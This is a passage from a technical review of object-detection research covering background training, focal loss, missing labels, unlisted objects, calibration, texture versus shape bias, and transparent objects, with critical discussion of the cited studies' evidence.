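Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, so it is of some use in identifying them. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images would have accepted between 67% and 78% of the unfamiliar photographs. The ordinary classifier was also more confident about noise than about classrooms, although a classroom photograph is surely closer to the training images.

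For the last column, half the images in each training step were noise, and the network was trained to spread its confidence evenly over the classes for them. It learned this perfectly for noise and fairly well for house numbers, but its confidence hardly changed on other photographs, which look more like the familiar images.

### Every region without a label counts as background

Training gives detectors far more examples of "none of these classes" than it gives classifiers. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, point out that the usual training loss implicitly treats every unlabelled region as background. If lamp-posts often appear unlabelled in street scenes, training repeatedly lowers the scores the detector gives them.

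Training does not correct the detector's scores for an object that never appears in the training images. COCO, for example, has few underwater photographs, so training rarely if ever lowers the "aeroplane" score for a shark. Wu and colleagues call such inputs "underconstrained", meaning that training does not determine the detector's response to them. The score depends on what the object has in common with the listed classes and with the backgrounds in the training images. A shark has a long body and fins that stick out like wings, and if the training backgrounds contain nothing similar, training will not have lowered the "aeroplane" score for that shape.

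*Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) criticises this way of training because it suppresses new kinds of object that a robot, for example, should find. The same suppression is useful in a detector that should report only listed classes, but it covers too few objects.

Faster R-CNN's background output is usually ignored, but Wu and colleagues used it to discard every box for which background had the highest score. On ordinary VOC images, precision rose from 0.54 to 0.70, while recall fell from 0.70 to 0.65. On driving scenes, precision rose from 0.61 to 0.76, while recall fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Most of the discarded boxes were wrong, and many were around small or partly hidden objects or near the edge of the picture. Some of Faster R-CNN's confident errors therefore come from ignoring what the background output has already learned. However, these tests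 used familiar images, and the background output has not been trained to handle objects missing from the training set.

The best evidence that the training signal affects confidence comes from an experiment that changed it. On images with objects that resemble listed classes, the boxes from a YOLOv10 model had an average confidence of 0.46. Wu and colleagues then trained the model further with similar objects as background, without changing the architecture or the score formula, and the average fell to 0.29.

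### Why training concentrates on hard examples

A one-stage detector examines about 100,000 locations per image, and background locations may outnumber those on objects by 1,000 to 1, according to *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), which introduced RetinaNet. Most background locations are easy to recognise, but there are so many of these easy locations that together they can dominate training.

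The reason lies in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The usual one is cross-entropy:

loss = −log(p_t)

Here p_t is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer. Suppose a detector handles 100,000 background locations well (p_t = 0.9) and 100 object locations badly (p_t = 0.1). The loss is 0.105 for each background location and 2.30 for each object location, or about 10,500 for all the background and 230 for all the objects. About 98% of the loss that training tries to reduce would come from locations that the detector already gets right.

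An old solution is hard-negative mining, in which developers run a partly trained detector, collect the background regions that it mistakes for objects, and train on those. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) notes that most successful detectors had used some form of it, and introduces a version that picks hard examples continuously during training. This version ranks the candidate regions by their loss, removes near-duplicates, and trains only on those with the highest loss.

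Lin and colleagues kept all the locations but changed the loss. Their focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the detector becomes more certain of the right answer:

focal loss = −(1 − p_t)^γ × log(p_t)

With γ = 2, which worked best in the experiments, a location with p_t = 0.9 has its loss divided by 100, while one with p_t below 0.5 has its loss divided by at most 4. In the example above, the total loss falls to about 105 for the background and 187 for the objects, so the hard cases now contribute most of the loss. Focal loss raised the accuracy of one RetinaNet model on COCO from 31.1 to 34.0 AP. A larger model reached 36.0 AP with focal loss, compared with 32.8 AP with the best version of online mining.

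Lin and colleagues examined about ten million background locations in a trained detector and found that a small fraction accounted for the vast majority of the focal loss. These locations look the most like objects, so training on them helps the detector reject lookalikes. But mining and focal loss can only draw on the training images. If no fox appears in those images, neither method can train the detector on one.

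Lin and colleagues also set RetinaNet's last layer so that every location began with a confidence of about 0.01, because training with ordinary cross-entropy otherwise failed. Since RetinaNet starts by rejecting everything, its high confidence in an unfamiliar object must come from what it learned about the listed classes.

### When a real object has no label

Unlabelled regions also contain objects from listed classes that annotators missed. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) puts the share of missed objects at 17% in COCO and 57% in an early version of Open Images. The detector learns to treat these objects, such as an unlabelled dog, as background.

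*Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) describes how training can penalise YOLO for a correct detection. If a dog in a training image is unlabelled, YOLO may still find it and give it an objectness near 1, but the target is 0 because there is no label.

Focal loss can give such a labelling mistake more weight. Suppose the detector assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the unlabelled dog and 0.1 to a patch of grass. The dog adds about 22 times as much to the loss as the grass with cross-entropy, and about 1,800 times as much with focal loss at γ = 2. Hard-negative mining has the same weakness, because correctly detecting an unlabelled dog looks the same as a confident false positive.

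Missing labels can still do less damage than one would expect. In *Soft Sampling*, a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC with 30% of the labels in each class removed became less confident about correct detections but still ranked them well. It apparently learned the general appearance of each class and did not memorise the unlabelled objects as background. The paper therefore recommends setting a separate confidence threshold for each class. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN also tolerate missing labels better than one-stage detectors. One likely reason is that two-stage detectors train on only a sample of the background regions and so skip many of the unlabelled objects.

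Most remedies reduce the weight of suspicious regions. For example, *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026) describes a method for YOLO that leaves a prediction out of the classification loss when the detector is confident about it in an area where labels may be missing. The confidence threshold differs by class and changes during training, and users choose which classes the method applies to.

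This could do harm outside the nests. A confident prediction in an unlabelled area may be an object the annotators missed, but it may also be a lookalike that the detector should learn to reject. Ignoring both protects the detector from bad labels but also removes some of the most useful examples for learning to avoid false detections. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) raises the reverse problem. Methods that repair missing labels usually assume that every object belongs to a listed class, so they still treat objects from other classes as background.

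### Following unlisted objects through a detector

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, tracked where 15,704 unlisted objects ended up in three versions of a detector with 20 listed classes.

The first version located 67.3% of the unlisted objects. It could output only listed classes, so it gave every one of these objects a wrong name. It called trucks "car" in 66% of cases. Because the design made these errors unavoidable, they are not evidence of how confident the detector was.

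The second version had an extra output for "not known", trained on every region that did not match a labelled object. The share of objects that received only listed names fell from 67.3% to 0.4%, though this count does not measure how many of the others also had a second box with a listed name. The extra output gave lower probabilities for unlisted objects (typically 0.69) than for plain background (typically 0.84). According to Zhang and colleagues, this is probably because an unlisted object often resembles a listed class, as a zebra resembles a horse.

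The detector kept only its 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and most of these were now background, so it reported only 0.52% of the objects as unknown. Just reversing the ranking of the "not known" boxes raised this to 37.6%.

The third version ranked boxes by an estimate of how well they fit an object of any kind. Zhang and colleagues trained this estimate only on boxes that overlapped enough with a labelled object, so that unlabelled objects would not count as bad examples. This version found 43.5% of the unlisted objects, and its accuracy on listed classes was 62.4 mAP, compared with 63.3 for the first version.

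The same basic detector can therefore separate many unlisted objects from both background and listed classes if it has an output for them. However, the training images in this kind of test can contain unlisted objects, such as trucks, without labels, and the "not known" output may have learned from them. This makes the result weaker evidence about objects that were entirely absent from training.

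### Why good calibration does not carry over

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 should be correct, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new environments. A calibrated detector may still be too confident about unfamiliar objects.

Calibration always refers to a particular set of images, as the definition in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes explicit. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.8 on familiar images, and 800 are correct. It is perfectly calibrated at that score. If it then draws another 1,000 boxes with the same score on images that contain only objects outside its classes, all of those are wrong. Only 40% of the 2,000 boxes are now correct, although the detector has not changed. On the second set of images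 alone, the only calibrated confidence is 0, because every box is wrong.

Recalibration usually adjusts a detector's confidence scores after training, using labelled images. Methods include temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from old scores to new ones. Neither adds information about the picture, so if a zebra and a horse produce the same raw outputs, they will still have the same confidence after recalibration. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* adds that these methods assume the labelled images are of the same kind as those the detector will be used on, and that errors in confidence can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image.

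Detectors are often poorly calibrated even on familiar images, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Calibration is also harder to measure for detectors than for classifiers, because a missed object has no confidence score to check and the non-objects in an empty picture can't be counted. The many boxes with scores near zero can also distort the usual measure of calibration error.

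*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises two studies in which conditions changed but the classes did not. Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to improve a detector's confidence scores on street scenes in fog, but its boxes were still less accurate than in clear weather. Oksuz and colleagues set a detector's thresholds on one driving dataset and tested it on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. Lowering the threshold could reduce such misses, but it would also let through more boxes around unfamiliar objects.

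## Do detectors rely on texture, shape or surroundings?

A detector that mistakes a shark for an aeroplane may be relying on the shark's smooth surface, its outline or the plain blue background. Each cue leads to different mistakes, so it matters which one the detector uses. Research on this question began with image classifiers, and the tests on detectors borrow its methods.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

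Many researchers used to think convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this view on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One of these networks was ResNet-50, which many detectors use as their first part, or backbone.

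ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a cat as a tabby with 71% probability, and a close-up of elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 81%. Geirhos and colleagues then applied the skin's texture to the cat photograph using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People still see a cat in the result, but ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with 64% probability. Its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

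They made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and car. All four networks in the test had classified every source photograph correctly, so none of them could fail just because it did not know the object or the texture. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is simple:

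shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of pictures assigned to the shape's category, and n_t is the number assigned to the texture's category. Answers that match neither do not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among the networks, AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. That result is harder to interpret, because a network trained only on photographs may fail on any drawing, whichever cue it uses. Geirhos and colleagues made the cue-conflict pictures to avoid this problem.

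One possible reason for the bias is that texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. BagNets are networks that process small squares of an image and cannot relate one square to another. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the correct class in its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet to make texture useless, redrawing every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The same BagNet scored only 10% when trained and tested on these pictures, while ResNet-50 scored 79%. The training also raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures from 22% to 81%. An ordinary convolutional network can therefore learn to use shape if texture doesn't help it classify its training pictures, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the bias.

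Geirhos and colleagues also used the networks as backbones for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, counting a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5:

| Training of the backbone | mAP on VOC |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 75.1 |

They credit the gain to shape, which makes sense because detection involves drawing boxes around whole objects. But the backbone trained only on restyled pictures, which had the 81% shape bias, brought no gain. It was also much worse at classifying ordinary photographs, which may have cancelled out a benefit from shape. The mixture may instead have helped because it was more varied. These four numbers are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

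### Was it really texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the cue-conflict test. First, the "textures" contain more than texture. Some consist of many copies of an object side by side, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised the shape of a small clock. Second, the texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. Third, people clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

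Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy was left. They cut each photograph into a grid of 3 by 3 pieces and shuffled them to disrupt the overall shape, or into 6 by 6 pieces to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified photographs from 16 categories, and this time people chose from a list of names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

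| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| Swin (a transformer) | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP (trained on images with text) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when images were shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid. A texture is a repeating pattern, so it should largely survive shuffling, and a network that used only texture would hardly be affected. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape.

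The first half of that argument is stronger than the second. Burgert and colleagues measured that a 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture. ResNet-50 may have kept 80% of its accuracy on smoothed photographs partly because so much texture remained. Shuffling also adds straight seams that ordinary photographs don't have, and these could confuse a network even apart from the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the leftover texture and the seams.

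Training made a large difference here too. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture, but the one with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle. Some of that improvement may be specific to the test, because modern training often involves cutting up or masking images, which resembles shuffling. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour, so a result from everyday photographs may not hold for a detector that works on satellite images.

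A more recent critique, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), examines both the cue-conflict pictures and the score. When 88 people tried to name the shape or the texture in the pictures, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Many of the pictures therefore don't contain two clear cues to choose between.

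The shape-bias score also counts only answers that match the shape or the texture, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that names them in 80% and 20% respectively. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the networks named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. About three quarters of their answers matched neither.

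Kim and colleagues propose a replacement that shows one cue at a time. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes by shape (such as clocks and hourglasses) and ten by texture (such as strawberries and brain coral). The score for each cue is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct class. For example, if the correct class ranks first, second and fourth in three pictures, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. The preference for texture is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores. For ResNet-50 it is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures.

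Kim and colleagues chose classes and pictures so that the two cues would be about equally easy to recognise, which pushes the result towards one half. The result therefore does not prove that ResNet-50 uses both cues equally in ordinary photographs. The new scores are more useful for comparing networks. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to score higher for both shape and texture.

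The old and new tests can give opposite results for the same change to a network. For example, developers often store a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it fits on a small chip. This appears to make networks rely more on shape when they are tested on the cue-conflict pictures, but the separate scores show that they become worse at recognising both cues and that their preference for shape falls.

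The original claim should therefore be narrowed to say that older ImageNet networks rely heavily on small local features and cope much worse than people when those features are disturbed or misleading. Whether to call these features "texture" or "local shape" depends partly on the size of the patch, and none of these tests clearly separates the two.

### Repainting the objects in COCO

Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Trapped in texture bias?*, applied style transfer to a task much closer to detection. They tested 68 models for instance segmentation, which means finding each object, naming it and marking its pixels. Many of these models are detectors with an added output for the pixels, such as Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN.

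Each model processed 61 versions of the COCO validation images: the originals and 60 altered copies. In some copies, Theodoridis and colleagues restyled the whole image with a painting. In others, they used COCO's hand-drawn outlines to restyle only the objects or only the background. They also varied the strength of the style, α, from 0 to 1:

restyled image = g((1 − α) × f(photo) + α × AdaIN(f(photo), f(painting)))

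The network f turns a picture into features, and g turns features back into a picture. AdaIN adjusts the photograph's features so that their overall statistics match those of the painting. At α = 0 the painting has no influence, but the photograph still passes through f and g, which slightly changes its fine shapes and textures. Any loss of accuracy at α = 0 therefore comes from this processing rather than from unfamiliar texture.

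The next table gives the average accuracy (AP) on altered images as a percentage of AP on the originals:

| What was restyled | Size of objects | No style (α = 0) | Full style (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | All | 58 | 18 |
| Whole image | Small | 19 | 4 |
| Whole image | Large | 78 | 28 |
| Objects only | All | 72 | 47 |
| Objects only | Medium | 70 | 48 |
| Objects only | Large | 87 | 56 |
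| Background only | Small | 63 | 63 |
| Background only | Large | 96 | 101 |

Restyling the whole image lowered accuracy by 82 points, but the processing alone, before any style was added, caused 42 points of that loss. The style itself can account for at most the other 40. For small objects, the processing caused nearly all of the loss. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that shape and texture can hardly be told apart in objects this small, which make up 41% of the objects in COCO.

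Large objects give the clearest evidence about texture. When only the objects were restyled, accuracy on large ones fell 13 points because of processing and another 31 because of style, although their outlines and surroundings were intact. Colour is unlikely to be the main reason, because most of the colour change had already happened at α = 0.3, while accuracy on restyled objects held fairly steady up to about α = 0.5.

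Outlines also matter. Strong restyling of a whole image can obscure the edge between an object and its background, while restyling only the objects keeps that edge sharp. At full style, accuracy was 18% when the whole image was restyled and 47% when only the objects were. Restyling only the objects also changes less of the image, but Theodoridis and colleagues tested this by adding random black and white dots instead of style, and concluded that the smaller area did not explain the difference. Still, no model took full advantage of the outlines. The models lost about half their accuracy on images such as a painted dog in an otherwise normal photograph, where the dog is obvious to a person.

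Restyling the background hardly affected accuracy on large objects but cut it by more than a third on small ones. Theodoridis and colleagues take this as a sign that models need context to recognise small objects. That is possible, but damage to the fine detail around the object's edge would explain the loss at least as well. The loss was the same with no style as with full style. If models relied on familiar grass or road around a small object, turning those surroundings into brushstrokes should have lowered accuracy further.

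Theodoridis and colleagues compared different model designs, using the same backbone where they could to keep the comparison fair. YOLACT++, a fast one-stage model, was the most robust overall. SOTR and SOLOv2, which predict each object's pixels first and derive the box from them, did best on medium and large objects. DETR, which was not designed mainly for segmentation, was the least robust. BMask and BCNet have special components for object boundaries, but surprisingly were no better than Mask R-CNN.

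Deeper backbones improved robustness, and Swin transformers were more robust than convolutional backbones of similar size. Deformable convolutions, filters that can shift the points they sample to suit the image, also helped consistently.

Pre-training had little effect. Models usually start from a backbone trained on ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues saw as the source of the texture bias. Theodoridis and colleagues found that backbones trained without labels did almost as well as those trained with them. The most robust combination was random initial weights with strong random resizing of the training images. Either training on COCO produces a similar bias, or the design of the model matters more. These results do not contradict the gain that Geirhos and colleagues saw on VOC, because none of the 68 models started from a backbone trained on restyled images.

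The study provides limited evidence about false detections because its published AP averages combine different kinds of error. AP falls if a model misses a restyled dog, calls it a cat or marks its pixels badly.

### What detectors look at when they are wrong

Lau and colleagues examined false detections more directly. They ran three tests on ordinary COCO images and on the images in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, which they collected from a detector's confident mistakes.

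In the first experiment, Lau and colleagues took each box from EfficientDet-D7 and swapped two random patches inside it three times, repeating the whole procedure ten times per box. The detector's confidence usually changed only modestly, and it still reported one scrambled shark as an aeroplane. They conclude that detectors are strongly biased towards local texture.

The test does not support such a specific conclusion. A patch of shark may contain an entire fin, which looks like the tail of an aeroplane. Swapping patches moves the fin without destroying it, so the detector may be responding to the fin rather than the skin. Lau and colleagues write at one point that the model relies on texture and small parts. Three swaps also disturb the image much less than a complete 6 by 6 shuffle, which greatly reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50. The test does show that the detector does not need the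 parts to be correctly arranged.

For the second test, Lau and colleagues used Mask R-CNN to cut out the most confident detection in each image and placed it on six new backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain and sky. On average, confidence changed little for both mistaken and ordinary detections. This stability is useful when a real object is in an odd place, such as an elephant in a living room, but it also means the detector does not use the water around a shark as evidence against "aeroplane".

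The third test used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a score. In 1,000 random images, EfficientDet-D4's scores for most classes came mostly from pixels inside the predicted box. When the detector misclassified a ceiling fan as an aeroplane, the important pixels were on the blades, not on the lamps in the middle or the surrounding room.

Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They made saliency maps, which show where a network's features respond most strongly, for a YOLOv10 model trained on VOC. On familiar images, the strongest responses were mostly on the object's body. On images of unfamiliar objects that the model labelled as birds, they were often on edges, corners or leaves. Many of these false detections occurred in green scenes full of trees. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training photographs to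 detect a bird from either its features or its usual surroundings, so leaves alone can trigger a detection.

Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "background". Wu and colleagues cropped their maps to the predicted box, so the leaves they describe are inside it. The gradient test counts everything inside the box as part of the object. A detector that mistook leaves in the box for a bird would therefore seem to ignore its surroundings in that test, so both results could be right.

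The background replacement results are harder to reconcile with the maps, because replacing the background also removes leaves that are inside the box but outside the object's outline. However, Mask R-CNN itself produced the outlines, so any leaves it mistook for part of a bird may have remained. Lau and colleagues also report averages, which could hide a minority of detections that depend on foliage. The maps and the background replacement results also came from different detectors.

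The evidence for foliage is weaker in other respects. Wu and colleagues show examples but do not count how many false birds depend on leaves. Their maps show where features are strong, but not whether those features raised the score for "bird". Experiments that replace the background are better evidence of cause because they measure the effect of changing the image. A direct test would be to replace only the leaves inside the boxes of false birds and check whether the detections disappear.

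Detectors most likely decide mainly from what is inside the box, including any background there, and use little of the wider scene when the object is large. Wu and colleagues also found that after they trained the model further with lookalikes as background, its responses on familiar images were more concentrated on the object. That fits their explanation, though the evidence is again limited to examples.

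### Confident answers to pure texture

If local patterns matter so much, a pattern alone might be enough to produce a class name. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, gave ResNet-50 5,640 photographs of 47 kinds of texture. It classified 73% of the honeycombed ones as honeycomb and 38% of the striped ones as zebras. It also classified a quarter of the polka-dotted ones as bibs. Hoak and McDaniel easily found several dotted bibs among ImageNet's photographs of bibs, which may explain this. The network did not show the expected link between scaly textures and fish or reptiles, and its most common label for scaly textures was honeycomb.

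These figures are shares of pictures and do not show how confident the network was. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) measured confidence on a larger set of 362,880 synthetic texture images. ResNet-50 was at or near 100% confident on over 25,000 of them, or about 7%. Texture alone can therefore produce a very confident answer, although it usually does not.

Hoak and colleagues also claim that texture explains why classifiers confidently mislabel the photographs in ImageNet-A, a collection of such failures. In their analysis, more than 90% of these photographs have a texture other than the usual one for their true class. But the analysis is partly circular, because it identifies a photograph's texture by comparing the network's output for that photograph with the network's typical outputs for each texture. If the network labels a bird as a honeycomb, its output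 will resemble the output for honeycombed textures, and the method will tend to report that texture whether or not it is there. In a check with ten graduate students, the method's answers matched theirs in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing, but the check used ordinary photographs, not the mislabeled ones.

A detector may react less strongly to texture than these classifiers because it can return no box, whereas ResNet-50 had to choose one of its 1,000 classes for every picture. None of these experiments measured how often a detector would draw a "zebra" box on a striped curtain.

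### Two opposite errors

A misleading surface can cause a detector to miss a real object or accept a false one. Theodoridis and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whom a detector may overlook because of an unusually patterned dress. The restyled COCO images are good evidence for this kind of error, though their scores also reflect wrong labels and inaccurately marked pixels. A detector could also make the opposite error and report a sofa with a zebra-print cover as a zebra. The evidence for this second error is less direct, because it comes from classifiers and from a shuffling test that cannot separate texture from small parts.

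Relying more on shape should reduce both errors, but it would make a detector easier to fool with an accurate copy. A bronze statue of a horse, for example, has a horse's outline but not its coat. Theodoridis and colleagues treat failing to recognise such a statue as an error, but a detector meant to count live horses should ignore the statue.

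## What do detectors make of transparent objects and unusual materials?

A wine glass has almost no surface pattern, so the texture inside its outline comes from whatever is behind it and changes when the glass moves. The glass itself contributes its outline, its highlights and the distortion of the background. If detectors depend heavily on local patterns, glass should be difficult for them to detect.

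An object can look transparent in a picture without being transparent. A shop window can reflect a passer-by over the goods on display, a double exposure puts two scenes in one frame, and software can paste in an object at 50% opacity. A detector whose classes include "wine glass" should report a real wine glass, but it would be wrong to report the reflected passer-by as a pedestrian standing among the goods.

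### How blending weakens an outline

One rule roughly describes all these cases:

pixel = a × object + (1 − a) × background

Here a is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Suppose an object of brightness 200 is in front of a background of brightness 80, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the object is solid, brightness jumps by 120 at its outline. At a = 0.3, a pixel inside the outline has a brightness of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 80 = 116, so the jump is only 36. In general, the jump is a × (object brightness − background brightness), so it shrinks in proportion to a.

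The background's texture loses much less contrast. If the tablecloth has stripes with brightness values of 80 and 140, they appear through the object as 116 and 158, which is still a difference of 42. The difference at the object's outline is only 36 over the dark stripes and 18 over the light ones, so the strongest edges inside the detector's box are the tablecloth's. *TransGraspNet* (2026) describes a similar fault in Mask R-CNN, where background textures show up in the masks of transparent objects and leave blurred edges or holes.

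Software that pastes in a half-transparent object usually applies this rule exactly. The rule is only approximate for glass, which also bends light. Light that meets a flat, 2 mm thick wall of ordinary glass at 30 degrees bends to about 19.5 degrees, then bends back as it leaves. This shifts its path by only about 0.4 mm, so the view through the wall hardly changes. Thick or curved parts, such as the stem of a wine glass, bend light much more and can make the edge easier to see than the rule predicts.

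Glass and overlays give a detector different cues. A reflected pedestrian still has a face and clothes, and their texture may be enough for a detection even though it is fainter than usual. A wine glass has little texture, but a detector can learn its highlights and distortions.

### Finding the glass in a photograph

Most research on transparent objects asks models to mark pixels rather than draw boxes. In *Segmenting Transparent Objects in the Wild*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced Trans10K, a set of 10,428 photographs with hand-drawn masks. It separates movable "things", such as cups and bottles, from fixed "stuff", such as windows and glass doors. The researchers trained 20 existing segmentation models on it, and the mean IoU between predicted and true pixels ranged from 34% to 85%.

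Their own model, TransLab, reached 88%. It predicts the outlines of transparent objects and uses them to direct its attention, because glass tends to have high contrast at its edges, while its interior can look like anything. On the hardest test images, the starting model scored 69.0%. Training it to also predict outlines raised the score to 70.3%, and feeding the outlines back into the model raised it to 72.1%.

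These gains are modest, and they do not show that outlines matter more for glass than for opaque objects, because the same experiment was not run on opaque objects. *Enhancing Transparent Object Pose Estimation* (2025) gave the YOLOX detector extra edge information about transparent objects, but this did not improve detection. The edges did help a separate network estimate the objects' position and orientation. The training set was small and entirely synthetic, and YOLOX may also have learned to find edges without help.

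TransLab's score fell from 92% on easy images to 72% on hard ones, but transparency was only one reason for calling an image hard. The hard images also had more objects, odder shapes and more overlap. TransLab's individual failures are more informative, as it missed parts of very clear objects and misclassified some with strong reflections.

Panes of glass are harder to detect than glassware. *Glass Surface Detection* (2025) attributes this to boundaries, which are typically easy to see on transparent objects but usually not on glass surfaces. TransLab's scores fit this explanation, with an IoU of 91% for "things" (such as cups) and 84% for "stuff" (such as windows). According to *MonoGlass3D* (2025), methods for finding panes use reflections, the surrounding scene and any visible boundaries. Some add cameras that measure polarised light or heat, but these are less widely available than ordinary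 cameras.

Models can also find glass where there is none. Sajjan, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *ClearGrasp*, trained a network to mark transparent pixels using rendered images of five plastic objects, then tested it on rendered and real images:

| Test images | IoU | Transparent pixels found |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered, same objects | 0.93 | 96% |
| Rendered, new objects | 0.94 | 98% |
| Real, same objects | 0.63 | 96% |
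| Real, new objects | 0.58 | 97% |

The network found nearly all the transparent pixels in every test, so the lower IoU on real images must come from marking pixels that were not transparent. For the objects from training, the two columns imply that the wrongly marked area was about 3% of the objects' true area in rendered images and about 53% in real ones. (This assumes that both columns average over the images in the same way.)

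Shadows were one cause of the errors. When bright light passes through glass, it forms patches of focused light, called caustics, inside the glass's shadow. Sajjan and colleagues think the network confused these with the highlights it used to recognise glass. Their rendering software did not reproduce caustics accurately, so the network could not learn the difference from the training images.

Transparent objects also mislead depth cameras, which often measure the distance to whatever is behind the glass. Sajjan and colleagues used the network's masks to discard those measurements and then estimated the missing depths. A robot with a two-fingered gripper picked up transparent objects in 72% of 50 attempts with this correction, compared with 12% without it.

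### Detectors and drinking glasses

Gajdošech, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Shaken, Not Stirred*, tested open-vocabulary detectors on six types of drinking glass on a table in front of a humanoid robot. YOLO-World scored 0.707 when any drinking glass counted, but only 0.191 when it had to name the type, such as a whisky glass or a wine glass. Grounding DINO scored 0.638 and 0.102. (The scores appear to be average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.)

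Gajdošech and colleagues conclude that transparent objects significantly reduce the performance of such detectors, but the scores support only the narrower conclusion that both detectors found drinking glasses fairly well and were poor at telling the types apart. Opaque copies might be just as hard to tell apart, since a whisky glass and a water glass differ mainly in their proportions.

In *Semantic Segmentation of Transparent and Opaque Drinking Glasses*, Blänsdorf, Pöllabauer and colleagues (2025) also found that similarity between types of drinking glass caused many errors. Allowing a glass to belong to more than one category raised the mean IoU of their segmentation models by up to 8 points. They rendered the same IKEA glasses in clear, coloured, frosted and opaque materials, so separate scores for each material would show how much transparency itself affects performance.

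The robot experiment could provide a similar comparison with real objects. After photographing each scene, Gajdošech and colleagues replaced the glasses with identical ones coated in chalk spray, because a depth camera can measure an opaque surface. The shapes, positions and lighting are the same in both sets of pictures, so running one detector on both would test the effect of the material alone.

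More data for testing detectors on glass is becoming available. *SEP-YOLO* (2026) adds a separate mask for each object to 9,491 Trans10K images, which originally had masks only for whole categories. It also uses a second dataset with 2,416 laboratory scenes and 14 classes of transparent equipment. It claims better results on transparent objects than earlier detection methods, but this comparison does not measure how much accuracy a detector loses when an opaque object becomes transparent.

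### Repainting glass as a solid object

Another approach is to change the image instead of the model. *GHOST* (Zhao, Gu and Gao, 2026) repaints transparent objects as opaque ones before passing the image to models that estimate depth or 3D shape. It marks the transparent pixels, estimates the object's opacity and brightness at each one, works out which way the surface faces, and paints an opaque texture that follows the shape.

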